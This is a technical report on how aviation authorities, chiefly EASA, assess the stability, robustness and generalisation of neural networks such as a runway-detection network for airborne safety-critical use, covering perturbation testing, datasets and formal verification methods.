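# Robustness and guarantees of learned models and learning algorithms for airborne safety-critical software

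## What airborne software approval asks of a trained model

Airborne software runs on an aircraft's own computers. Before an aircraft may carry it in a role that affects safety, the developer must satisfy an aviation authority that the software does what it should and nothing else that could endanger the flight. Developers have long done this by showing how they wrote and tested the code. Machine learning disrupts this approach because a learned function's behaviour comes mostly from example data and a numerical fitting procedure rather than from code that engineers write by hand.

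Approving a learned function for safety-critical airborne use calls for evidence about both the trained model and the learning algorithm. The trained model is the fixed function that will run in flight after engineers convert it for the aircraft computer. Its output should not change unduly when noise or weather disturbs its input. The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that produced the model from a training set, settings and a random seed. It should not produce a materially different model when the data or the seed change slightly.

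A neural network can take the image from a forward-looking camera and return the pixel positions of the runway's four corners, which other software uses to work out where the aircraft is on its approach. A visual landing guidance system was the test case of the first joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*).

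### How conventional software earns approval

The governing standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Safety engineers first assess how a failure of the function would affect the aircraft. The severity of that effect determines the function's design assurance level (DAL): A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. The DAL determines how much evidence the developer must produce and how much of it someone independent must check.

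The developer then writes requirements, refines them until a programmer can code from them, and records which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code traces back to. Testers also work from the requirements. For example, if a requirement is to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 200 feet with the landing gear up, a tester can derive test cases without seeing the program. Engineers must also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

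Developers check the requirement-based tests by measuring structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests execute. Code that none of them reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement. At DAL B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At DAL A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the landing-gear warning, a test at 150 feet with the gear up executes the line that sounds the alarm. DAL B requires another test at 300 feet, where the decision is false, and DAL A requires a third at 150 feet with the gear down, to show that the gear condition also affects the outcome.

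### Where the argument breaks for a neural network

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes which links in this chain fail. Traceability is among the first to fail. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and a human reader cannot interpret them. The developer of the runway network can state a requirement ("locate each corner to within three pixels") but cannot point to the weights that carry it out, because nearly all of them contribute to every answer.

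Structural coverage is a bigger problem, because it can still be measured but the result means very little. The program that executes a simple network is short. For each neuron, it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds them up, replaces a negative sum with zero and passes the result on. Processing a single photograph runs all of this code, including both outcomes of the one branch in the loop, because some sums are positive and others negative. This is why Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that one test case can give 100% coverage. If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, coverage would most likely still be complete, even though the network could no longer find a runway.

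Testers run conventional software on only a sample of its possible inputs. They can pick a few altitudes to represent a whole range because the code visibly treats every altitude in that range the same way. A trained network's code does not show which inputs it treats alike, so testers cannot justify a sample in this way. There are 256^262,144 possible 8-bit grey images of 512 by 512 pixels, a number with more than 631,000 digits, and testers cannot infer from a correct answer on one image alone how the network will handle the same image with a little noise added. Much of the evidence about stability is an attempt to justify extending test results to similar, untested inputs.

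DO-178C still applies to software that runs a trained model, but it leaves a gap concerning what the weights do. EASA expects developers to apply existing software guidance to the program that executes the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite two earlier industry reports which concluded that the traditional methods are insufficient *on their own*. The difficulty isn't randomness, since a frozen network computes a fixed function, and Bezzecchi and colleagues are right to insist that its outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable".

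### From examples to a frozen model

EASA will at first accept only models that developers train offline, before the aircraft flies. Most of its guidance concerns supervised learning, which works from examples with known answers; for now it admits unsupervised learning, which does without those answers, only in items of low criticality (DAL D on an aircraft). The runway network is a case of supervised learning. The developer collects pairs of an input $x_i$ and the wanted output $y_i$: here, an image and the true corner positions, which carry some error of their own because a person or an instrument had to measure them. A loss function $L$ scores how far the network's answer lies from the wanted one. Training adjusts the weights $w$ to make the average loss small:

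$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\hat f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training usually starts from random weights and usually takes the images in random order, so a different random seed can produce different weights. The developer compares candidate models and settings on a second set of images, the validation set, and doesn't use a third, the test set, until after choosing one model. The developer then freezes the weights. EASA's guidance for systems that assist people or team up with them, *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (2024), rules out models that keep learning in service.

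If the data determine the model's behaviour, assurance has to cover the data as well. In an early statement quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge is to guarantee that training on a sample of data carries over to unseen operational data. EASA's answer is learning assurance, the planned and systematic actions that show the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the learned component meets its requirements, generalises well enough and is sufficiently robust to disturbance.

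### The declared domain and the W-shaped process

Such a claim is meaningful only if the conditions it applies to are stated. The operational design domain (ODD) declares the ranges of conditions in which the learned function is meant to work. For the runway network, it would give ranges for distance to the runway, approach angle, time of day and visibility, as well as camera properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. EASA derives the ODD from a broader description of how the whole system will operate. The ODD's ranges may be narrower than the system's, for instance in weather, or in exceptional cases wider, where extra training data improve the model. One range may also depend on another; for example, the visibility limit may be lower by day than by night.

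The ODD partly replaces traceability. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the 2026 draft of the Concept Paper, EASA now calls the ODD a "proxy" for traceability, because the developer cannot link an output to a rule but can show that it arose within declared limits. This is weaker than traceability, since an investigator can tell from it that the network should have worked on a given image, but not why it failed.

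Engineers draw conventional software development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code on the left and the tests against those requirements on the right. EASA and Daedalean adapted this into a W for learned models. The developer still starts by setting requirements for the learned part and ends by verifying that it meets them, but two smaller cycles come in between. In the learning cycle, the developer prepares and checks the data, chooses the metrics, candidate architectures and training environment, trains the model, and evaluates it on the test set. In the implementation cycle, the developer converts the model for the aircraft computer, checks that the converted version has kept its properties, and has the handling of data and learning verified independently.

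Cima and colleagues correct a misleading phrase in the first joint report to make clear that the repeated rounds of training and validation must not involve the test set. If the runway network fails its test and the team goes back to improve the data, EASA warns that the old test set may no longer be valid and the team may need to collect a new one.

### The objectives

Within this process, EASA numbers the objectives an applicant has to meet. Those marked LM cover learning, and those marked IMP cover implementation. Eight of them directly concern stability, robustness and guarantees.

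| Objective | Concerns | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Trained model | Provide generalisation bounds in numbers |
| LM-11 | Learning algorithm | Provide an analysis of its stability |
| LM-12 | Trained model | Verify its stability across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Trained model | Verify its robustness in adverse conditions |
| LM-14 | Trained model | Check the bounds of LM-04 on the test data |
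| IMP-06 | Conversion | Verify that no step has harmed the model's defined properties |
| IMP-09 | Inference model | Verify stability again, on the executable version |
| IMP-10 | Inference model | Verify robustness again, on the executable version |

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026 on Proposed Issue 03, which extends the scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports a move toward requirements for each aviation domain.

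LM-04 and LM-14 are about averages. The generalisation gap $G$ is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation, and EASA wants a statement of the form

$$P\big(G < \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta$$

where the probability runs over the training sets that the developer might have drawn. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the gap would stay below one percentage point for more than 99.9% of such sets. EASA concedes that for large networks the known bounds are often too loose to be of use unless the amount of training data is unreasonable, and it lets applicants work from a large test set in the meantime. Even a tight bound leaves individual images open. A network can be right on average and still jump when a little noise falls on one particular approach.

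That jump is the business of LM-12. The first joint report of EASA and Daedalean, from 2020, expresses model stability as an implication between two distances:

$$\|x-x'\| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\| < \varepsilon$$

Any two inputs less than δ apart must give outputs less than ε apart. (Here δ and ε are distances, though above they stood for a probability and an error gap.) The applicant must choose both values, and EASA asks only that the size of the disturbance be representative of the ODD.

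The choice of distance measure also affects what a guarantee covers. In an image of 262,144 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, faint noise might shift every pixel by two grey levels out of 255. The noisy image is then 0.008 from the original if distance is the largest change in any one pixel, but 4.0 away in Euclidean distance. A single dead pixel that turns from white to black gives a distance of 1 on either measure. The noise is therefore a much smaller disturbance than the dead pixel on the first measure and a larger one on the second, so a guarantee in one measure may be of little use against the disturbance the camera produces.

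Stability does not imply correctness either. A network that always puts the runway in the middle of the picture is perfectly stable. The two requirements can even conflict. Suppose the applicant measures the difference between images by the largest change in any pixel, sets δ at three grey levels and ε at three pixels, and extends the ODD into fog so thick that the runway differs from its surroundings by only two grey levels. Two images whose runways are fifty pixels apart can then differ by less than δ. A stable network must give answers within three pixels of each other for both images, so at least one answer is wrong. The applicant therefore has to choose δ and the limits of the ODD together.

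For LM-13, the applicant tests the model on edge cases, which are extreme in one declared condition of the ODD, and corner cases, which are extreme in several at once. EASA mentions snow and fog. It also includes inputs from outside the ODD and "adversarial" cases, which do not derive from any requirement but may still disrupt the function. EASA considers formal methods promising here, though so far limited to local evaluations. These methods prove a property mathematically instead of testing it on samples.

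Much of this applies again after the model is converted to executable form. Under IMP-06, the applicant first lists the properties that conversion must preserve. EASA expects that testing alone will not be enough and that specific methods, such as formal methods, will be necessary. IMP-09 repeats LM-12 for the executable version. IMP-10 repeats most of LM-13, but EASA's suggested means of meeting it omit the adversarial cases. LM-11 has no counterpart because the learning algorithm is not installed on the aircraft.

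### A faulty model and a faulty way of making models

LM-11 also has the weakest wording of the objectives. EASA asks for verification of the trained model but only "an analysis" of the learning algorithm. It lists the disturbances to consider, including replaced data points, labelling errors, random initialisation and the tuning of settings. But the requirements that an applicant should fix before training include acceptable levels for the model's stability and robustness and none expressly for the algorithm's. The closest criteria are limits on bias and variance, and a separate objective (LM-07-SL) that requires evidence that the training process is reproducible. Issue 02 does not prescribe stricter notions from learning theory, such as uniform stability, for this objective.

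The authority has reason to examine the learning algorithm even if only one frozen model ever flies. Suppose the team trains the runway network twice on the same images with different seeds, and both models pass the test set with the same score. On wet asphalt at dusk, of which the data contain few examples, model A finds the runway and model B marks a parallel taxiway. The team installs A, and tests in those conditions find no fault. Yet the seed, rather than the data, evidently determined how each model behaves there. A may fail in other conditions that are rare in the training data, and the test set will not reveal those failures if it also has too few examples of them. The same problem arises when the team retrains after a camera change, because A's good results are then a poor guide to how the new model will behave.

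A stable learning algorithm can also produce faulty models. Ten training runs may give ten models that agree closely on every image, yet all ten may fail to detect the runway when a worn sensor adds faint stripes to the picture, because every training image came from a new camera. Only disturbing the input would expose this defect, because repeated training would again produce models that agree. Evidence for LM-11 therefore cannot replace evidence for LM-12, or vice versa.

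### Three meanings of robustness

"Robustness" has three different meanings across the aviation standards and the machine-learning literature. In DO-178C, it is software's ability to keep operating correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions. For example, if the camera delivers a frame with half its rows missing, the runway software should reject it in a defined way and carry on. In LM-13, EASA uses the word for acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions, where the frame may be valid but show a runway under snow. In machine-learning papers, a robust network is usually one whose answer holds under any small change to a given input, such as two grey levels of noise in a clear-day image.

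The last of these is the local form of what EASA calls model stability, which concerns all inputs within a set distance of one fixed input. A proof that a network is "robust" around a thousand test images is therefore evidence mainly for LM-12, and only around those images, while EASA wants stability verified throughout the ODD. The proof also helps with LM-13 to the extent that hostile inputs are small changes too. It offers almost no evidence about snow, because a snow-covered runway differs from a bare one by far more than the distances in such proofs.

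## Testing a model with disturbed and adverse inputs

In a perturbation test, the tester takes an input with a known correct answer, alters the input in a controlled way and measures how much the model's output changes. Small changes within the ODD give evidence for LM-12, and harsher changes give evidence for LM-13.

### A perturbation test, step by step

The tester chooses disturbances based on the sensor and the ODD. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP research project, lists the usual disturbances for images: random noise from heat and electrical interference, blur from movement or poor focus, lost pixels or lines, changes in brightness, and fog, snow, rain or dirt.

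The range of each disturbance should come from physical quantities. Suppose the runway network receives images that are 512 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, so that one degree near the centre covers about 7.7 pixels. If vibration turns the camera at up to 20 degrees per second and the shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second by day, the image smears over up to about 1.5 pixels. At dusk, an exposure four times as long smears it over up to about 6 pixels, so a test that stops at 1.5 pixels is too mild if the ODD includes dusk.

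The tester must still know the correct answer after disturbing an input. Blurring an image leaves the runway corners in place, but rotating it moves them, so the tester must rotate the reference answer too. Some disturbances also produce images outside the ODD. For example, the MLEAP report to EASA notes that a fixed camera would never show the sky at the bottom of the picture.

The tolerance comes from the system requirement. Suppose the landing system may overestimate the distance to the runway by at most 10% and calculates that distance from the runway's apparent width. With this camera, a 45-metre-wide runway appears 66.5 pixels wide at 300 metres and 60.5 pixels wide at 330 metres. The measured width may therefore be six pixels too small, which allows an error of three pixels at each of the two near corners. At 3,000 metres, the same 10% allows only 0.3 pixels per corner, so a three-pixel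 limit would be ten times too loose. The network's ordinary error also uses up part of the allowance. If the network misplaces a corner by up to two pixels on clean images at 300 metres, the disturbance may add only one.

An average can hide the failures that matter most. If 995 of 1,000 disturbed images leave the output unchanged and five shift a corner by 40 pixels, the average shift is only 0.2 pixels. The tester should therefore also count the images whose shift exceeds the tolerance.

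The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks distinguishes between these two measurements. Part 1 describes a general workflow, and Part 2 covers formal methods. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, in December 2025. Under this draft, a tester can measure how much overall performance drops between normal and disturbed data, or what share of individual tests fail. Either way, the developer must set and justify the threshold before the assessment. Otherwise, the developer could look for the point where performance collapses and declare everything short of it sufficient.

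### Searching for the worst disturbance

Random noise seldom comes close to the worst case. For small changes to an image, a corner's predicted position shifts by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times that pixel's influence. Random changes mostly cancel out in this sum, but aligned changes, which all push the corner the same way, add up. With $n$ equally influential pixels, an aligned pattern has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of typical random noise of the same strength. For 262,144 pixels, that is a factor of 512. If random noise of two grey levels typically moves a corner by 0.05 pixels, an aligned pattern of the same strength could move it by about 25 pixels, as long as the approximation holds.

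A tester can look for such patterns with the same calculus that trains the network. Training computes how the loss changes with the weights; the search keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with the input pixels. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps:

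$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\delta\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(\hat f(x^{(k)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\delta$ returns any pixel that has strayed more than δ from its original value to the nearest allowed value. With a limit of two grey levels and steps of one, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps rising goes to 101, 102 and then 103, which the projection resets to 102. (Despite the name, the search climbs, because the tester wants the error to grow.)

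The ISO draft names both methods and measures adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum disturbance. The runway network does not classify, so the equivalent measure is the share of images on which the search moves a predicted corner beyond its tolerance.

A search that finds an input breaking the limit proves that the model is unstable at that image. If the search fails, a damaging input may still exist. The search may have stopped at a local peak when there is a higher one elsewhere in the allowed set, or it may have started where the gradient is zero and had no direction to follow. If repeated searches from random starting points also fail, that is stronger evidence that the model is stable, but only a formal verifier can rule out a violation for every input in the set.

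A damaging pattern also does not predict failures in service, because camera noise is very unlikely to match the network's weaknesses by chance. The draft suggests estimating the probability of a violation with methods from reliability engineering. One of them, multi-level splitting, approaches rare failures in stages by keeping the random disturbances that came closest to a failure and sampling again around them. The model passes if the estimated probability is below a critical value set in advance. The draft also lists quicker indicators, such as an estimate of the smallest disturbance that would change a decision, but recommends them only for comparing models.

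### Changes in the scene

A physical change that is harmless to a pilot can change pixel values greatly. If the camera turns by one degree, the whole runway shifts by about 7.7 pixels. Pixels along its edges switch between dark grass and white paint, a difference of perhaps 100 grey levels, so a guarantee for changes of two grey levels does not apply. The correct answer also shifts, so a network whose output did not change would fail the test. If $T$ is the shift, the tester should compare the network's answer on the shifted image, $\hat f(T(x))$, with its answer on the original image after the same shift, $T(\hat f(x))$.

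Fog needs its own physical model because its effect depends on distance. Contrast falls roughly as $e^{-3d/V}$, where $d$ is the distance to the object and $V$ the visibility. At 1,500 metres, a runway that differs from the grass by 60 grey levels in clear air differs by 13 when visibility is 3,000 metres, and by less than one when visibility is 1,000 metres. The ground just ahead of the aircraft loses far less contrast. A filter that greys the whole photograph equally therefore produces an image that no camera would take in fog, and passing a test on such images is weak evidence that the model works in fog.

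Physical changes are easier to test systematically than pixel changes because six numbers (three for position and three for angle) fix the camera's pose. A simulator can step through the declared ranges of these numbers, which would be impossible with 262,144 separate pixels. The result then depends on how closely the simulator's images resemble real ones.

### Combinations of conditions

Conditions that are harmless separately may cause a failure when combined. The ISO draft therefore requires testing each disturbance alone, where possible, and in "meaningful combinations". The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Five ODD parameters with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

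A common compromise in software testing is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Suppose the parameters are distance, height of the sun, dirt on the lens, haze and yaw (the sideways angle of the nose), each graded from 0 (mild) to 3 (severe). Pairwise coverage then needs only 16 tests. The three digits in each cell below give the grades of dirt, haze and yaw, in that order.

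| | Sun 0 (high) | Sun 1 | Sun 2 | Sun 3 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance 0 (near)** | 000 | 123 | 231 | 312 |
| **Distance 1** | 111 | 032 | 320 | 203 |
| **Distance 2** | 222 | 301 | 013 | 130 |
| **Distance 3 (far)** | 333 | 210 | 102 | 021 |

For any two parameters, each of the 16 combinations of grades occurs in exactly one test. Suppose the network fails only when the runway is far away, the sun is low and the lens is very dirty, because the dirt scatters sunlight over a small target. That failure occurs in 16 of the 1,024 combinations but in none of the 16 tests, because the only test with a distant runway and a low sun has a clean lens. The table covers 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values.

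A larger set of 64 tests can cover every triple, but it could still miss a failure that requires four values together. Engineers can also add triples that they have physical reasons to think could cause failures, such as this one. In either case, each cell represents a condition, so the tester has to fill it with images of many runways. The model could also fail at values between the chosen grades.

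### What MLEAP measured

EASA started MLEAP to find practical ways to meet its learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project, and the conclusions are theirs rather than EASA's. Numalis has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions because it sells Saimple, one of the project's formal-analysis tools, and edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

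The project had three aviation use cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It also used smaller open-source examples, including a network that detects craters in a space lander's images.

The crater network's proven stability depended heavily on the shape of the disturbance. The consortium used a formal tool called ERAN to test it. When every pixel could vary at once by one grey level, the consortium proved that the decision could not change for 1,212 of 1,312 images. When the pixels could vary by two grey levels, it proved this for only 157. The remaining images may still be stable, because the method overestimates the range of possible outputs. The consortium then confined the disturbance to a thin line, like the streak that gamma radiation leaves on a sensor. Even when the pixels on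 that line could take any value from black to white, it proved stability for 50% of the images. This overall figure hides a large difference between the two classes, with 67.5% proven stable in one and 24.6% in the other.

For the damage detector, the consortium applied blur, noise and brightening to 522 test images, with intensities from 0 to 9. The detector failed on both types of dent under horizontal blur, vertical blur and brightening. Under general blur, it failed on one type at most intensities, and its performance on the other fell sharply before levelling off at about 30%. The consortium suspects that this difference comes from imbalanced training data or from one type being harder to detect. The horizontal and vertical blur increased in steps of ten pixels, so the results can't show how well the detector works when the blur is only one or two pixels.

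Two speech models transcribed 3,595 recordings played at increasing speed. Both held up fairly well until the recordings were about 25% shorter, after which one of them, KALDI, deteriorated faster. Accents were a bigger problem. The project's target was a word error rate of 10%, but KALDI averaged between 88% and 91% on samples of German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents at the original speed. Speeding up the German-accented recordings raised the rate to about 97%. This drop in performance is small only because the error rate was already so high. A threshold for the drop is therefore meaningless without a minimum level of performance on undisturbed data.

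For LM-11, the consortium also examined the learning algorithm by retraining the crater network with parts of the training set removed. Accuracy varied by up to 20%, and removing more images sometimes restored it. In one case, accuracy fell sharply after the removal of images that mostly showed craters from directly above, then recovered after the removal of images that showed them at an angle of about 30 degrees. The network had apparently learned two kinds of crater and needed a balance between them. The larger speech model did not fit in the memory of the project's graphics processor, and a single training run on ordinary processors would have taken an estimated 2,000 days.

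The report to EASA recommends statistical methods for LM-11, where retraining may be too expensive, and formal methods for LM-12. For LM-13 it recommends either statistical tests along the border of the ODD or dangerous scenarios devised by experts. In *MLEAP Final Report*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues rate statistical methods as suitable for assessing the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model, though only through sampling. They consider formal methods unsuitable for the learning algorithm, which is probably too large. For the trained model, they find that formal methods usually give only local results. The experiments support this choice of methods, but they did not produce a model that met the objectives under realistic camera or speech disturbances.

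### Runway detection on synthetic and real images

Photographing real landings in every condition is expensive and sometimes dangerous. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides a landing dataset of mostly synthetic images, with some hand-labelled frames from real landing footage. It also includes the image generator, which labels the runway corners automatically.

The successor dataset, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), has about 110,000 synthetic images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. It covers 260 major airports, and those used for testing are excluded from the training set. Its ODD runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold and up to three degrees to either side of the approach path. The ODD includes only good weather, partly because some of the image sources cannot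 produce night scenes or bad weather.

The labels have to be more accurate than the tolerance. The same runway's position differs by up to several metres between sources, and with this dataset's camera a three-metre error moves a corner by about 2.7 pixels at 1,000 metres. Bougacha and colleagues therefore worked out the runway coordinates separately for each source.

The tested detectors draw a box around each runway. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, reaches a set threshold. Average precision (AP), the standard score, combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of true runways found, across confidence levels. At a threshold of 0.5, a box shifted sideways by a third of its width still counts as correct. A detector trained only on runways within the ODD had an AP of 0.967 at that threshold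 but 0.697 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Only the averaged figure begins to reflect whether the box is accurate enough for the next stage.

The source of the training images also made a large difference. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. It had evidently learned features of X-Plane's graphics, which a test on X-Plane images alone would not reveal. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. But all five are synthetic, so good results across them do not show that a detector will work on images from a real camera.

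In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested on real photographs instead, using private Airbus data. They had 1,000 real daytime training images from 19 airports and generated 10,000 synthetic ones in X-Plane 12, half of them night scenes. The test sets contained 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight other airports. No model was trained on real night images. AP here is out of 100 and averaged over the stricter thresholds.

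| Training images | AP on real day images | AP on real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with real and synthetic features aligned | 67.5 | 43.8 |

A detector that looked adequate by day could barely find runways at night. Adding synthetic night images to the training data raised the night score by 28 points, which is strong evidence for including them. The best model still scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. It was trained with a penalty for representing real and synthetic runways differently, but it beat random mixing of real and synthetic images by only 0.4 points at night, a difference too small to matter on 200 images.

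By day, models trained on synthetic images performed nearly as well as models trained on real ones, but the comparison is too uneven to show that the gap between synthetic and real images has closed. The synthetic set was ten times larger and covered 199 airports, the real images were repetitive, and all the models had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Running one detector on real photographs and on synthetic copies of the same scenes would measure the gap more directly. The ISO draft calls such matched inputs "minimal pairs", which differ only in the property under test.

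### Inputs from outside the ODD

A landing system will eventually receive images that its developer excluded. The ISO draft distinguishes robustness within the intended domain from out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns conditions that typically occur outside that domain. The draft also includes familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions under out-of-distribution robustness. For example, if the runway network moves from an airport with mostly midday arrivals to one with mostly dusk arrivals, the overall error rate can rise even if every image lies within the ODD.

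Bougacha and colleagues tested a runway detector just outside its ODD. They labelled a runway "Extended ODD" if some parameter exceeded its normal range but stayed within twice the limit. The detector trained only inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 Extended ODD runways. Adding such runways to the training set raised the number to 7,808, but the strict AP inside the ODD fell from 0.697 to 0.627 because the metric counted the extra detections as false alarms. To avoid this penalty, they devised a score that includes or excludes each Extended ODD runway after detection, whichever favours the detector.

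Whether the extra detections are an improvement depends on the system. A margin of good performance beyond the ODD protects against small errors in judging where its boundary lies. But the extra detections are a hazard if the rest of the system assumes that a detection means the aircraft is on a permitted approach.

A separate detector can score how unusual each input appears and flag unfamiliar ones, so that the system discards the model's answer or hands over to the pilot. One score is the entropy of a classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over several answers. Another comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. Both scores can miss an unfamiliar image if the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

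To evaluate such a detector, testers collect familiar and unfamiliar inputs and vary the alarm threshold. At each threshold they record the share of unfamiliar inputs caught and the share of familiar ones wrongly flagged. The area under the resulting curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Testers often also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs.

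Even with these figures, most of a detector's alarms in flight could be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames with a 5% false-alarm rate, and one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. For every 1,000 frames, it raises about 50 false alarms and one genuine one. At ten frames per second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would help only if the errors were not clustered, but they probably are, because neighbouring frames look so alike.

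The score also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. Street scenes are easy to tell from runways, so a detector can score almost perfectly on them and still accept an approach one degree outside the permitted cone. The detector may also reject a rare but permitted view of a runway because the training set has few like it. An applicant therefore needs to test with inputs from just outside each border of the ODD as well as distant ones, and to check separately that the detector does not reject rare conditions inside the ODD.

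## Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification covers every possible disturbed image in a region, whereas testing leaves most of them untried. The user gives a verifier the trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier either proves that the condition holds for every input in the region or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. For the runway network, the region could be every image whose pixels each differ from those of one photograph by at most two grey levels, and the condition could be that every predicted corner lies within three pixels of its true position.

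A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a genuine counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown", which only leaves the applicant with less evidence, whereas an unsound one can report a proof for a network that violates the property. Soundness therefore matters more for approval, but it isn't sufficient, because a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless.

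### Bounds from intervals and straight lines

Most of these methods were developed for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative sum with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Interval propagation, the cheapest method, carries a lower and an upper limit for each number through such a network. If a neuron adds inputs between $l_i$ and $u_i$ with weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, its smallest possible sum is

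$$\underline{z} = b + \sum_{w_i>0} w_i\, l_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\, u_i$$

Swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the largest possible sum, and the ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

A network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) returns the absolute value of its single input x. If x lies between −1 and 1, y never exceeds 1. Interval propagation bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1 and adds these bounds, which gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. It therefore cannot prove that y is at most 1.5. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in one neuron and −1 in the other, but interval propagation does not track that both neurons depend on the same x.

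Splitting the region at x = 0 makes it possible to prove the condition. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same bounds on y. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer, and the final interval is often too wide to prove anything.

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that intervals lose. A ReLU whose sum cannot change sign within the region is simply z or 0 and needs no approximation. If the sum can lie anywhere between a negative $l$ and a positive $u$, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

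$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The CROWN family of methods starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it reaches a linear expression in the network's inputs. Its largest value over a box is easy to compute. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When CROWN adds these bounds, x cancels out, which proves y ≤ 1 without any splitting.

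The slope α also affects the result. With α = 0 for ReLU(x) and α = 1 for ReLU(−x), the lower line for y is −x, which falls as low as −1. With equal slopes, the line is 0 everywhere, which matches the true minimum of y. A version called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

Even with the best slopes, the proven bound can be higher than the function's true maximum. The function y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, but for x between −1 and 1, the lines prove only that y is at most 0.75. A verifier that has to prove y ≤ 0.6 needs a more exact method.

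### Exact encodings and their cost

Mixed-integer programming describes each ReLU exactly with a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. If a is the ReLU's output, the solver imposes

$$a \ge 0,\quad a \ge z,\quad a \le u\,\delta,\quad a \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

With δ = 1, these inequalities force a = z, and with δ = 0 they force a = 0. The solver then looks for the largest y over all combinations of the δ variables. The absolute-value example has four combinations. Two allow only x = 0 and the other two reach y = 1, so the solver finds the exact maximum.

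Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat each ReLU, with input z and output a, as a logical choice in which either z is positive and a = z, or z is not positive and a = 0. They combine a search over these choices with linear arithmetic. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, many SMT solvers record that set and never try it again. In the example, a solver would soon record that x and −x cannot both be positive.

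Both encodings are complete, but deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is in NP because fixing which ReLUs are active leaves only linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. It is as hard as anything in NP because a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause of three terms has at least one true term.

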